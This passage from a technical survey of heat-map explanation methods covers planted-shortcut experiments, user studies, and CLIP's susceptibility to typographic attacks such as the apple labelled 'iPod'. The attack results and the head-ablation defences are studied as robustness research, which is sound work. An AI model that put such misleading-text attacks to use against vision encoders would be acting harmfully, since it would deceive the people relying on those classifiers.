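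Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, directly measure how much a model relies on the cue. They add the cue to pictures that the model does not assign to the cue's class, then measure the share that the model now assigns to that class. They treat a model as relying on the cue if this share is above 85%, and as normal if it is below 10% for every cue and class they tried.

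The control model also helps identify methods that highlight anything conspicuous. Such a method will highlight the cue in every model, so a map of the shortcut model alone would make it look successful. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) introduced an early public benchmark for such comparisons, using partly artificial images and models whose relative reliance on a feature is known.

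### A white square in the corner

Birchfield (2026) includes Grad-CAM in a small teaching demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a book whose text an AI model wrote, according to the preface. The demonstration compares only two small convolutional classifiers, both trained to tell cats from automobiles using 300 tiny photographs of each. For one of them, the shortcut model, every automobile photograph in the training set had a white 5 × 5 pixel square in the top left corner. The square covers about 2.4% of the picture, so a randomly placed peak in the Grad-CAM map would rarely land on it.

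| Model | Test pictures | Accuracy | Plain gradient peak in the corner | Grad-CAM peak in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clean | 86.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Original | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |
| Shortcut | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |

The accuracy figures alone establish the shortcut. On marked pictures, the maps locate the square almost perfectly. The original model's maps never peak on it, although it is just as visible.

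In 92% of the clean pictures, Grad-CAM's peak lies on a corner that contains nothing unusual. The map can still be faithful to the model. If the prediction depends on whether the square is present, the corner matters even when it is empty, because painting a square there would probably change the prediction. If the clean test set has as many cats as automobiles, always answering "cat" would score 50%, so the shortcut model's accuracy of 63.0% suggests that it misclassified many unmarked automobiles as cats because the square was missing.

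Grad-CAM multiplies channel weights by the activations already present, so it can't show the effect of a square that isn't there. Something in the empty corner must already activate the network. This convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and pools over all positions at the end, so it can distinguish a corner from the rest of the picture only through the border, for instance through the blank padding usually added around an image. A filter that learned to detect a white square next to the border may respond faintly to the border alone, and rescaling would turn even a faint response bright red. The border can't be the whole explanation, since the original model's peaks avoided the corner.

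Birchfield attributes Grad-CAM's advantage over plain gradients to averaging, which smooths out pixel noise. Another possible reason is that a plain gradient shows the effect of a very slight brightening, and a slightly brighter corner may be too unlike a white square to trigger the filter.

Someone who saw red on the same empty corner in many images would have good reason to investigate, but could not tell from the maps that the missing cue was a white square. The red corner would be even weaker evidence on a CLIP transformer, because isolated spots also appear on empty background where the encoder stores information about the whole image.

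### Useful or merely visible?

A white square is both useful to the shortcut model and easy to see. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, separated the two. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a pale, translucent watermark made up of a logo and a line of text. They trained small convolutional classifiers under three conditions:

- The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the class.
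- It was on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it carried no information about the class.
- It was on none of the pictures.

Models from the first condition learned the shortcut. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on similar test pictures, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Models from the second condition scored about 89% on both sets.

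Clark and colleagues then made maps of the same test pictures with and without the watermark. For each map, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average importance of all pixels. A ratio of 1 means that the area is as important as the picture's average. The watermark covers about 12% of the picture, so at a ratio of 2 it receives about 24% of the total importance. The table shows the average rise in this ratio when they added the watermark to pictures of cats. It includes two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer according to fixed rules.

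| Method | Watermark mostly on dogs | Equally on both | Never seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.76 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| LRP-ε | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.13 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.10 | 0.79 | 2.05 |

The values in the first column are only slightly higher than those in the second, but they should be by far the highest if the maps mainly reflected what the models had learned to use. Every method gave the watermark the most additional importance in models that had never been trained on one. An edge detector, which uses no information from any model, produced a rise of 0.72.

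Clark and colleagues also found that whether the picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been useful in training explained only 2% to 3%. The smaller figure somewhat understates the effect of training, because it is a share of all the variation, most of which comes from adding the watermark. With LRP-αβ, the ratio rose by 1.10 in models that relied on the watermark and by 0.79 in models for which it was useless, a difference of about 40%. Still, a user with a single model and a single map would have nothing to compare with, and could not tell which of the two kinds of model they had.

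The study judges maps by a stricter standard than faithfulness. A model's output can depend on something that carries no information about the class, and a faithful map should then highlight it. The models trained without the watermark were slightly less accurate on images that contained it, so it affected their scores. Some of the importance in the last column may therefore be correct.

That defence does not apply to another of their results. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures contained the same information, and newly trained models performed almost exactly as before. Yet with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered its relative importance in all three conditions. With Integrated Gradients, it did so in the two conditions where the training images included watermarks.

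Much of this follows from how these methods calculate importance. In a simple linear model, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies each pixel's value by its weight. A pale pixel with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 has an importance of 0.45. After the inversion, its value is 0.1 and its weight is −0.5, so its importance is only −0.05, although the model treats the picture exactly as before. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance after the inversion, which is more consistent with a bias toward sharp edges than toward large pixel values.

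Another experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Every method except Deconvolution assigned more importance to the lightness channel when the pictures were brighter, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the corner demonstration, where neither kind of map peaked on a square that the model did not use, because the two measurements differ. A watermark can receive twice the average importance without containing the map's highest point. The methods differ too. The demonstration used plain gradients, which are not multiplied by pixel values, and Grad-CAM, which multiplies its weights by activations in a late layer. Clark and colleagues tested neither, so their figures don't show how strongly a class activation map tends to highlight conspicuous things.

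Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found false alarms with plain gradients too. They planted a hospital tag in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, then trained some models that relied on the tag and others that did not. They compared the maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The scores below measure structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass.

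| Pictures | Does the model rely on the tag? | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Yes | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays | No | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs | Yes | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | No | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map better for the models that ignored the tag. Structural similarity is a crude measure here because it also rises when two maps are blank in the same places. But the small gaps agree with Clark and colleagues' finding that a map can highlight a cue the model doesn't use.

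A map that highlights a watermark or a paper label is weak evidence that the model relies on it, because text has sharp, high-contrast edges, and some methods highlight such edges whether or not the model uses them.

### Whether people notice

An accurate map is useful only if the viewer draws the right conclusion from it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images in which all the birds were against the sky and all the dogs were in a bamboo forest. The network could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests 97% of the time. They then compared the maps from 15 methods with a mask of the background. The similarity ranged from 0.06 to 0.70 and was at least 0.44 for 13 of the methods, so most maps did point to the background.

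In a separate test, 54 people played the role of quality testers for a company that sells models for classifying animals. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings were:

| Map shown | Normal model | Model relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 4 | 2 |
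| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

Two of the three kinds of map seem to have helped. Most participants who saw the background model said the map had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants rejected models trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. People cannot detect a shortcut this way as long as the model's answers are correct.

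The 2022 study tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible shortcuts. Participants again rated models that classify dog breeds, with one of three kinds of explanation or with the predictions alone. Influence functions pick out the training pictures that most affected a prediction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced TCAV, which needs example pictures of a concept, such as pictures with a tag, and measures how often a shift towards that concept inside the network would raise the class score.

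| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad lowered the median rating for the shortcut model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, which is not a clear rejection. Telling people about possible shortcuts did not lower it further. Only people who knew what to look for and had TCAV results rejected the model. TCAV tests a named cue directly, so people don't have to find it in a picture.

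*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* is closer to the case of the apple labelled "iPod", because its participants had to judge whether a classifier had used a picture or the words written on it. Fifty people looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps for the captioned zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The maps came from two networks, one trained on pictures whose captions were always right and the other on pictures whose captions were always random words. Each participant saw four pictures at a time with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

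Participants knew which two cues to compare, the picture and the caption, but they identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For cabs, both networks relied more on the picture, but people who saw maps of the network trained with correct captions thought the caption mattered more. Participants were about as likely to be highly confident in wrong answers as in right ones. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right answer, the other did not. The study was small, covering two networks and two methods.

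Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 other studies of people using heat maps and found that the maps can help, but often make no difference or even do harm. When the task was to judge the model, the maps helped mostly when its prediction was wrong. If that holds for shortcuts too, maps would help least on pictures where the cue is present and leads the model to the right answer.

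### Confirming a suspected cue and finding an unknown one

Adebayo and colleagues recommend that someone who already suspects a cue make maps of pictures that contain it, for the class it is thought to indicate. In their experiments, these maps highlighted visible cues such as the tag, but the approach failed for a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the similarity to the ideal map was at most 0.21 for any of the four methods, even though the researchers knew where the blur was.

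Because of the false alarms, such a map needs a second test, and the obvious one is to add or remove the cue and measure the output. This test can show by itself whether the cue affects the output, as the accuracies of 98.0% and 63.0% did for the white square. The map adds a location, which helps if the user suspects "something in the background" but doesn't know which part.

Finding an unknown cue is harder, partly because the user may never look at a picture that contains it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps of normal and shortcut models on pictures without the cue. For the tag in hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that users would not notice the problem from the maps. But by their own rule of thumb, similarity below 0.4 is weak, so the maps from those three methods did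 change. How much of the change came from the shortcut is unclear, since maps of two normal models might differ by as much.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, concluding that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut. Measuring that difference is useful for ranking methods, but someone who has only one finished model has no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

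Pooling many maps may be more practical. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides pictures into meaningful segments and summarizes how much importance each kind of segment receives across many pictures. It reports finding shortcuts that appear in only a small fraction of the pictures. This works only if the cue becomes its own segment, and in Adebayo and colleagues' tests of a different method, automatic segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of pictures. A conspicuous watermark could also rank high in the summary for the reason Clark and colleagues identified, so researchers would still have to remove it and measure the output.

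The models in these experiments were ordinary classifiers, many of them small convolutional networks and the larger ones ResNet-50s. Neither Clark and colleagues nor Adebayo and colleagues tested Grad-CAM. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about maps for CLIP or SigLIP, but the experiment needs a control whatever the model. Researchers could repeat it with a contrastive encoder by fine-tuning two copies on captioned pictures. They would add a marker only to pictures of dogs for one copy and to random pictures for the other. They would then check how much the marker raises the similarity score for "a photo of a dog" in each copy before comparing the maps.

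With a contrastive encoder, changing the prompt is an easier control. If the paper label on the apple is as bright in the map for "library" as in the map for "iPod", on a common colour scale, its brightness probably has little to do with what the label says. If it is bright only for "iPod", visual prominence alone cannot explain the difference. CLIP already responds to written words, so an experimenter can add a word to a picture and measure its effect on the score directly, without first training the model to rely on it.

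## Written words or objects: what maps and internal interventions show

Goh and colleagues had CLIP classify an apple as one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with and without a small paper label on it that read "iPod". Without the label, CLIP gave "Granny Smith" (the apple's variety) a probability of 85.6% and "iPod" 0.4%. With the label, it gave "Granny Smith" 0.1% and "iPod" 99.7%.

The similarity scores moved much less than these percentages suggest. The gap between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, divided by the logit scale. At a scale of 100, the lead of "iPod" over "Granny Smith" was

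ln(0.997 / 0.001) / 100 = 6.90 / 100 ≈ 0.07

with the label, and

ln(0.004 / 0.856) / 100 = −5.37 / 100 ≈ −0.05

without it. Near certainty therefore came from a difference of 0.07 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1, and the label shifted the gap by about 0.12. The percentages do not reveal whether the label raised the score for "iPod", lowered the score for "Granny Smith", or did some of each.

### What separate maps leave open

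Chen and colleagues used this photograph to illustrate gScoreCAM. Their map for "Granny Smith" highlights the fruit, and their map for "iPod" highlights the label. They conclude that CLIP could tell the apple, the "iPod" and even the background apart, and that it answered wrongly only because the picture contains several things and the task allows one answer. They call such a task ill-posed.

The maps support part of this. They differ although the picture is the same, so the bright label in the "iPod" map is not just a response to a conspicuous object. But each map shows where one prompt finds support, and the answer depended on the two prompts together. The scores below are invented, except that they match the gap of 0.07. They show three things that might happen if someone covered the label:

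| Effect of covering the label | "iPod" | "Granny Smith" | Lead of "iPod" | Label's value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Label visible) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | |
| "iPod" loses its support | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| "Granny Smith" mostly recovers | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Both scores fall equally | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0 |

In all three cases, the "iPod" map could peak on the label and the "Granny Smith" map on the fruit, even though in the last case the label did not affect the choice. The photograph without a label makes that case very unlikely here, but a user with only one photograph and two maps could not rule it out.

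gScoreCAM is also badly suited to telling the first two cases apart. All its weights are positive, so it cannot show the label counting against "Granny Smith". The weights for each prompt also add up to one, whatever the prompt's score, so the brightness of the two maps says little about which prompt had more support, even on a common colour scale.

To explain the model's choice between "iPod" and "Granny Smith", one can map the difference between their scores. A gradient method does this by backpropagating from the "iPod" score minus the "Granny Smith" score and keeping both positive and negative values. A masking method hides each region and records how the difference changes. Such a map would give the label 0.12 in the first two cases and 0 in the third. Distinguishing the first two would still require the individual scores.

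The map for the probability of "iPod" is a poor substitute because it would mostly contrast "iPod" with classes other than "Granny Smith". Cai's formula weights each rival class by its probability, and "Granny Smith" has 0.1% while the other 998 classes share about 0.2%.

### Is it a mistake at all?

In 2021, before gScoreCAM existed, Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, made an argument like Chen and colleagues' in his *Alignment Newsletter*. He suggested that CLIP might well "know" that the picture shows an apple with "iPod" written on a piece of paper, but that the list of classes offers no way to express this. He cautioned against saying that CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod. A reader replied that more careful prompts greatly reduce the effect, and Shah concluded from this that CLIP does know the difference.

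A better score for a longer prompt is weaker evidence than that, because "an apple with a label that says iPod" could match the picture well just by containing both words. Comparing its score with that of "an iPod with a label that says apple" would help test this. If CLIP scores the two about equally, it has detected an apple and an "iPod" but not which one is the writing. This could easily happen, since CLIP matches an eggplant and a lemon to "a purple lemon".

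Whether the task is ill-posed depends on what the score is for. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and a word in a picture is often good evidence about its caption. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, found text in about 40% of the 1.1 billion pictures they used to train CLIP models. Correct text helps CLIP classify pictures. In an experiment summarized in Shah's newsletter, Stanislav Fort added the right class name to small test pictures, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. The apple labelled "iPod" is a reasonable result for someone searching for pictures connected with iPods, but an error for someone sorting pictures by the objects in them. The sorting task is well-posed, because the picture contains an apple and no iPod.

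Cao and colleagues also showed that the behaviour comes largely from the training pictures. They wrote the name of an easily confused class on each ImageNet test photograph. A model trained on all 1.1 billion pictures scored 68.66% on the clean photographs and 35.73% on the altered ones. A model trained only on the 0.7 billion pictures without text scored 70.77% on the clean photographs and 68.78% on the altered ones.

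### Changing the word

Even a map of the score difference cannot separate the letters from the paper around them. Changing the picture can:

| Change | If "iPod" loses its lead | If "iPod" keeps its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Cover or blur the letters but leave the paper | The writing mattered | The paper or something else was enough |
| Put a nonsense word of the same shape in its place | The particular letters mattered | Any writing was enough |
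| Move the label into the background | Its place on the fruit mattered | The label has its effect from elsewhere too |

Moving the label also tests the map, since the bright region should move with the word if the word still affects the difference.

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) ran the covering test on a large scale in *SCAM*. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside the object. The researchers then made a second version of every photograph by painting over the writing in the note's own colour, so that the note stayed in place and the fill looked natural.

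The encoder had to choose between the object's name and the word written on a note. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 chose the object's name in 99.1% of the photographs with covered writing and in 40.1% of those with visible writing, so the paper the word was written on did not mislead it. A general disturbance from ink marks is also a poor explanation. If the marks had only obscured the evidence for the object, the encoder would have guessed between the two names and been right about half the time. Instead, it favoured the written word, across photographs containing 206 different words.

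A nonsense word is a stricter control than blank paper, but it might keep part of the effect if it resembles "iPod", because CLIP can represent the spelling of strings that aren't words. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) drew strings of random letters as pictures and tested whether CLIP could match each picture with the right string among 20,000. It succeeded for 61.8% of the nonsense strings and 76.4% of real words. In a related example from Cao and colleagues, the word "goose" on a picture of a duck can also draw CLIP towards the meaningless prompt "goase". Comparing a close misspelling with an unrelated string would show how much the effect depends on spelling.

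Materzyńska and colleagues added random strings, half of them real words and half nonsense, to ImageNet photographs, and CLIP's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 33.0%. Few of these strings can have named another class. Some of the loss may come from letters that hid part of the object, but the result suggests that writing weakens the evidence for an object as well as supplying evidence for something else, as in the second case of the invented example. Researchers who use a nonsense word should therefore record both scores, not just which is higher.

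None of these changes distinguishes a response to spelling from a response to meaning, but writing a different word for the same thing could. Materzyńska and colleagues ran a similar test, leaving out the text encoder and matching photographs with pictures of written class names. CLIP's image encoder matched 15.6% of scene photographs and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs with the right name, where guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Ordinary text prompts of the same simple kind gave 37.3% and 56.7%, respectively. The image encoder links a written word with the look of the thing it names, but much more weakly than the two encoders together link a prompt with a photograph.

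### How large the effect is

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 contrastive encoders. On average, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower with the handwriting visible than with it covered. It was 36 points lower when they replaced the handwriting with the same words in a computer font. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which some of the encoders chose the object:

| Encoder | Training data | Writing covered | Handwriting | Computer font |
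|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool | 99.5 | 74.7 | 68.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 | 52.3 |
| ViT-B/16 SigLIP | WebLI | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |

OpenAI's encoders are much more affected than most, so the apple is close to a worst case. Among ViT-B/16 encoders trained by the OpenCLIP team, accuracy on images containing handwriting varied widely with the training data, from 68.4% to 91.8%. One encoder, trained only on pairs to which OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had given high similarity scores, reached 71.2%, while the encoder trained on the unfiltered collection reached 88.7%. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passed on the weakness of OpenAI's model.

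They also conclude that smaller patches make an encoder more susceptible. Among encoders trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32 did best and most of those with 14-pixel patches did worst. But the evidence is weak, because the largest model, ViT-bigG/14, did better than ViT-B/16, and the encoders differ in size as well as patch width. If the pattern holds, words most influence the encoders whose grids can best separate a word from its surroundings.

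Westerhoff and colleagues describe computer-written words as a reliable stand-in for handwriting. They are right about which pictures are affected, since about 95% of the photographs in which handwriting misled an encoder also misled it with a computer font. But the font has a larger effect, misleading the average encoder in roughly 150 further photographs. A heat-map method that finds computer-written words could therefore still miss fainter effects of handwriting.

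Results for larger systems give some support to the idea that CLIP represents the object and the word separately. LLaVA, a family of models that take in pictures and write text, uses OpenAI's 336-pixel ViT-L/14 as its image encoder. On its own, this encoder chose the object in 33.9% of the photographs with handwriting. The largest LLaVA model in the test chose it in 84.9%. LLaVA's language model works from the encoder's patch tokens, not from the single image vector. The patch tokens must therefore have contained enough information to identify the object in most of the pictures where the similarity scores favoured the word. Smaller LLaVA models with the same encoder chose the object in only 40% to 58% of the photographs, so this information was not easy to use.

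### Separating spelling from appearance

Experiments on the network itself can show what kind of information a region supplied, which a map cannot. Goh and colleagues looked at individual channels in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNets, the same channels that a class activation map adds up. Many respond to both a thing and its written name. One responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". OpenAI describes another that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man.

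This can make class activation maps ambiguous. Suppose a channel responds both to iPods and to the word "iPod", and it is active on the label. The channel has only one weight, so the map shows the label in red whether the channel responded to the letters or to the label's resemblance to an iPod. But Goh and colleagues also found channels that respond to spelling alone, such as one for words ending in "-ing", so the layer contains some information about letters that is separate from what the word means.

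Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether information about written words can be separated from information about objects in CLIP's final image vector, which has 512 numbers in the ViT-B/32 they used. They trained two matrices that each turn this vector into a shorter one. For the "learn to spell" matrix, they rewarded matches between written words in pictures and the same words as text, and penalized matches based on the object. For "forget to spell", they reversed the rewards and penalties. An extra training term kept each matrix close to a plain projection, which can discard some directions but cannot stretch the others.

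| Vector | Numbers | Names the object in clean photographs | Names it with a random string added | Matches a picture of a real word with its text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 512 | 56.7% | 33.0% | 76.3% |
| Learn to spell | 64 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 91.9% |
| Forget to spell | 256 | 50.4% | 40.6% | 1.4% |

With only 64 numbers, the spelling version matched words better than the full vector did and lost nearly all ability to recognize objects. "Forget to spell", however, lost six points on clean photographs, and the random strings still lowered its score by about ten. Materzyńska and colleagues say their method separates the two capabilities cleanly, which is true of spelling but overstates how well object information survives without it.

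The result also holds for real objects with handwritten labels. On 180 photographs of 20 objects with 8 misleading words, CLIP chose the right object in 49.4% and the "forget to spell" version did so in 77.2%, although it was trained only on computer-written text. The projections also changed the output of a picture generator that adjusted an image to raise CLIP's score for a prompt. With the original vectors, the generator often wrote the prompt into the picture. The rate at which a text detector found the prompt's letters was 55 percentage points higher with "learn to spell" than with "forget to spell".

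In an ideal version of this method, a projection Q would keep exactly the directions that carry spelling, and the score could be split in two:

v · t = (Qv) · t + ((I − Q)v) · t,

where v and t are the image and text vectors, scaled to length 1. If most of the lead of "iPod" over "Granny Smith" came from the first term, then spelling decided the answer, whatever the label looked like. The real projections fall short of this because Materzyńska and colleagues trained them separately, so the two parts need not add up to the score. They also work on a vector that has no positions. The projection could show that spelling mattered, but with words on both a label and a box in the background, it could not show which one.

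### Switching off the heads that carry words

Two newer studies trace how written words get into the image vector. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied OpenCLIP transformers of several sizes. They wrote the name of a wrong class on photographs and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the network's internal values as input. One probe predicted the object from the class token, and the other predicted the written word.

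In the final layer, the probe for the written word was more than 99% accurate in every model. Its accuracy was low in the early layers and rose abruptly in the second half of the network, while accuracy for the object probe rose gradually. Attention layers added information about both, and the feed-forward networks tended to remove some of it.

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the similarity score depends on it. Hufe and colleagues therefore looked for the attention heads that pass information about the written word to the class token. They added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of the class token's attention to image patches went to the text in each head. Most heads showed no preference for the text, but for a few in the second half of the network, the text's share of attention was more than two standard deviations above the average.

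They then switched off heads in order of this share by setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They kept a head switched off only if this improved accuracy on photographs with misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one percentage point. The final selection never exceeded 10.1% of the heads. Because they chose the heads for their effect on pictures with computer-written words, improvement on such pictures partly reflects that choice. Accuracy also rose on photographs of real objects with real labels, which is better evidence.

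Hufe and colleagues also varied how much the class token attends to itself rather than to the image patches. In the selected heads, they fixed its attention to itself at α and divided the remaining 1 − α among the patches in the original proportions. Raising α steadily weakened the influence of the written word, and lowering it strengthened that influence. In one example, a photograph of a firearm with the word "banana" on it, the defence raised the probability of "firearm" from 3.2% to 75.4%. Since the picture stayed the same, this is evidence that attention in these heads causes the written word to influence the prediction.

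Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, object that *Dyslexify* shows where a head's attention goes without checking what information the head takes from that location. The same objection applies to attention-based heat maps. Their study breaks each head's output into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and judges the features in two ways without class labels.

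The Clarity Score is the average similarity between the pictures that activate a feature. It is high for a feature that responds to Siamese cats, because those pictures look alike, and low for one that responds to a particular string of letters, because those pictures may have nothing else in common.

The other measure is a small heat map of its own. For a feature in one head, each token j gets the value

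a_j (g_j − Σ_i a_i g_i),

where a_j is the class token's attention to token j and g_j measures how strongly that token's content activates the feature. A token gets a positive value only if its content supports the feature more than the attention-weighted average does. Liu and colleagues add text to pictures at known positions, discard negative values and compare the average on text patches with the average on the others. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the result is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75.

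The two measures largely agreed on which heads in the last fifth of the network deal with words. This agreement is informative, because the Clarity Score does not use the position of the text. Liu and colleagues then moved all the class token's attention in these heads away from the patches. The table shows the percentage of objects that five OpenCLIP transformers named correctly, on average:

| Heads switched off | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Materzyńska's photographs | PAINT |
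|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Chosen by *Dyslexify* | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Chosen by low Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Chosen by attribution to text | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

The last three columns cover collections of photographs of objects with misleading written words. The most striking gain, almost 37 percentage points, came from switching off the heads with low Clarity Scores on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs. The loss on ordinary photographs is small on average, although it reached 2.9 points in the largest model. Switching off a head only when its output is unusually strong reduced this loss to 0.4 points.

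The intervention removes everything these heads take from the patches, including any information about objects, so the results do not prove that the heads carry only information about written words. But accuracy on ordinary photographs drops so little that most of what the encoder needs to recognize their objects must come through other heads.

These results support one part of Chen and colleagues' interpretation. The network still contained evidence for the object, and that evidence determined the answer again once the word had lost much of its influence. The results count against the other part, that the picture simply contained several objects. In these transformers, the word reached the class token largely through a small group of attention heads that respond to writing, and a second object would not reach it that way. The apple result came from a convolutional CLIP without such heads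 in its main layers, so this explanation may not hold there in detail.

### Which region and which head

When Liu and colleagues draw heat maps for single features, the maps match the results of internal experiments. Maps for features in the word heads highlight written text, and maps for features in the object heads highlight objects such as a mallard or a film camera. The match is partly circular, because the researchers had sorted the heads by how much of this same attribution fell on text. Still, a single-feature map supports a stronger conclusion than a map of the similarity score, because the feature already has an independent description.

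An ordinary heat map adds up the contributions of all the heads. Suppose that the lead of 0.07 could be divided exactly between regions and heads. These two invented encoders would then produce the same map of the score difference:

| | Label | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder A, word heads | 0.11 | 0 |
| Encoder A, other heads | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Encoder B, word heads | 0.01 | 0 |
| Encoder B, other heads | 0.11 | −0.05 |
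| Map for either encoder | 0.12 | −0.05 |

Encoder A responded to the writing and encoder B to the look of the label. Separate maps for each attention head would distinguish the two encoders, but the usual methods for transformers average over the heads or, like Grad-ECLIP, merge them into one. *Dyslexify* found that information about the written word begins to reach the class token in the second half of the network, so some of it may already be there before the last attention layer, the only one that Grad-ECLIP examines.

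Switching off the word heads can also test the maps themselves, much as planting a cue does, but without retraining. Using the same picture and prompts, a researcher could map the difference between the "iPod" and "Granny Smith" scores before and after the change, once they had checked that "iPod" no longer scores higher. If the map is faithful, the written label should lose most of its value. Methods that compare patches directly with the prompt, such as CLIP Surgery, would probably do badly, because Hufe and colleagues' intervention changes only what the class token receives. It affects the patch tokens only indirectly, through the attention they pay to the class token. The map could therefore stay almost the same while the encoder's prediction changed from "iPod" to "Granny Smith".

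## What maps have revealed about existing models

In a planted-cue experiment, researchers know what the model relies on because they set it up that way. When they study an existing model, a map can suggest that the model relies on a particular cue, but they have to change the image or the model to test whether it does.

### How BiLRP compares two pictures

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, examined several image encoders for hidden shortcuts. The study first appeared as *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). Researchers call models that give right answers for the wrong reasons "Clever Hans" models, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it.

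Their method for encoders, BiLRP, explains why two pictures have similar image vectors, so it needs no prompt. It measures similarity by the dot product

y = Σ_k Φ_k(x) Φ_k(x′),

where Φ_k(x) is the k-th entry of the vector for picture x. For each entry, layer-wise relevance propagation divides the value among the regions of the picture. BiLRP then multiplies each region's share in one picture by each region's share in the other and adds up the products over all entries.

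Suppose two X-rays have vectors with only two entries, and their regions contribute as follows:

| Entry | First X-ray, text | First X-ray, lungs | Second X-ray, text | Second X-ray, lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. Pairing the text in the two X-rays contributes 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4, half the total, and pairing the lungs contributes 2. The remaining 2 comes from pairing the first X-ray's lungs with the second's text. A heat map of the first X-ray alone would assign 4 to the text and 4 to the lungs, without showing that the text matched text in the other X-ray.

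Two images of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, one from each image. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore group pixels into patches and draw lines only between pairs of patches whose contribution isn't close to zero.

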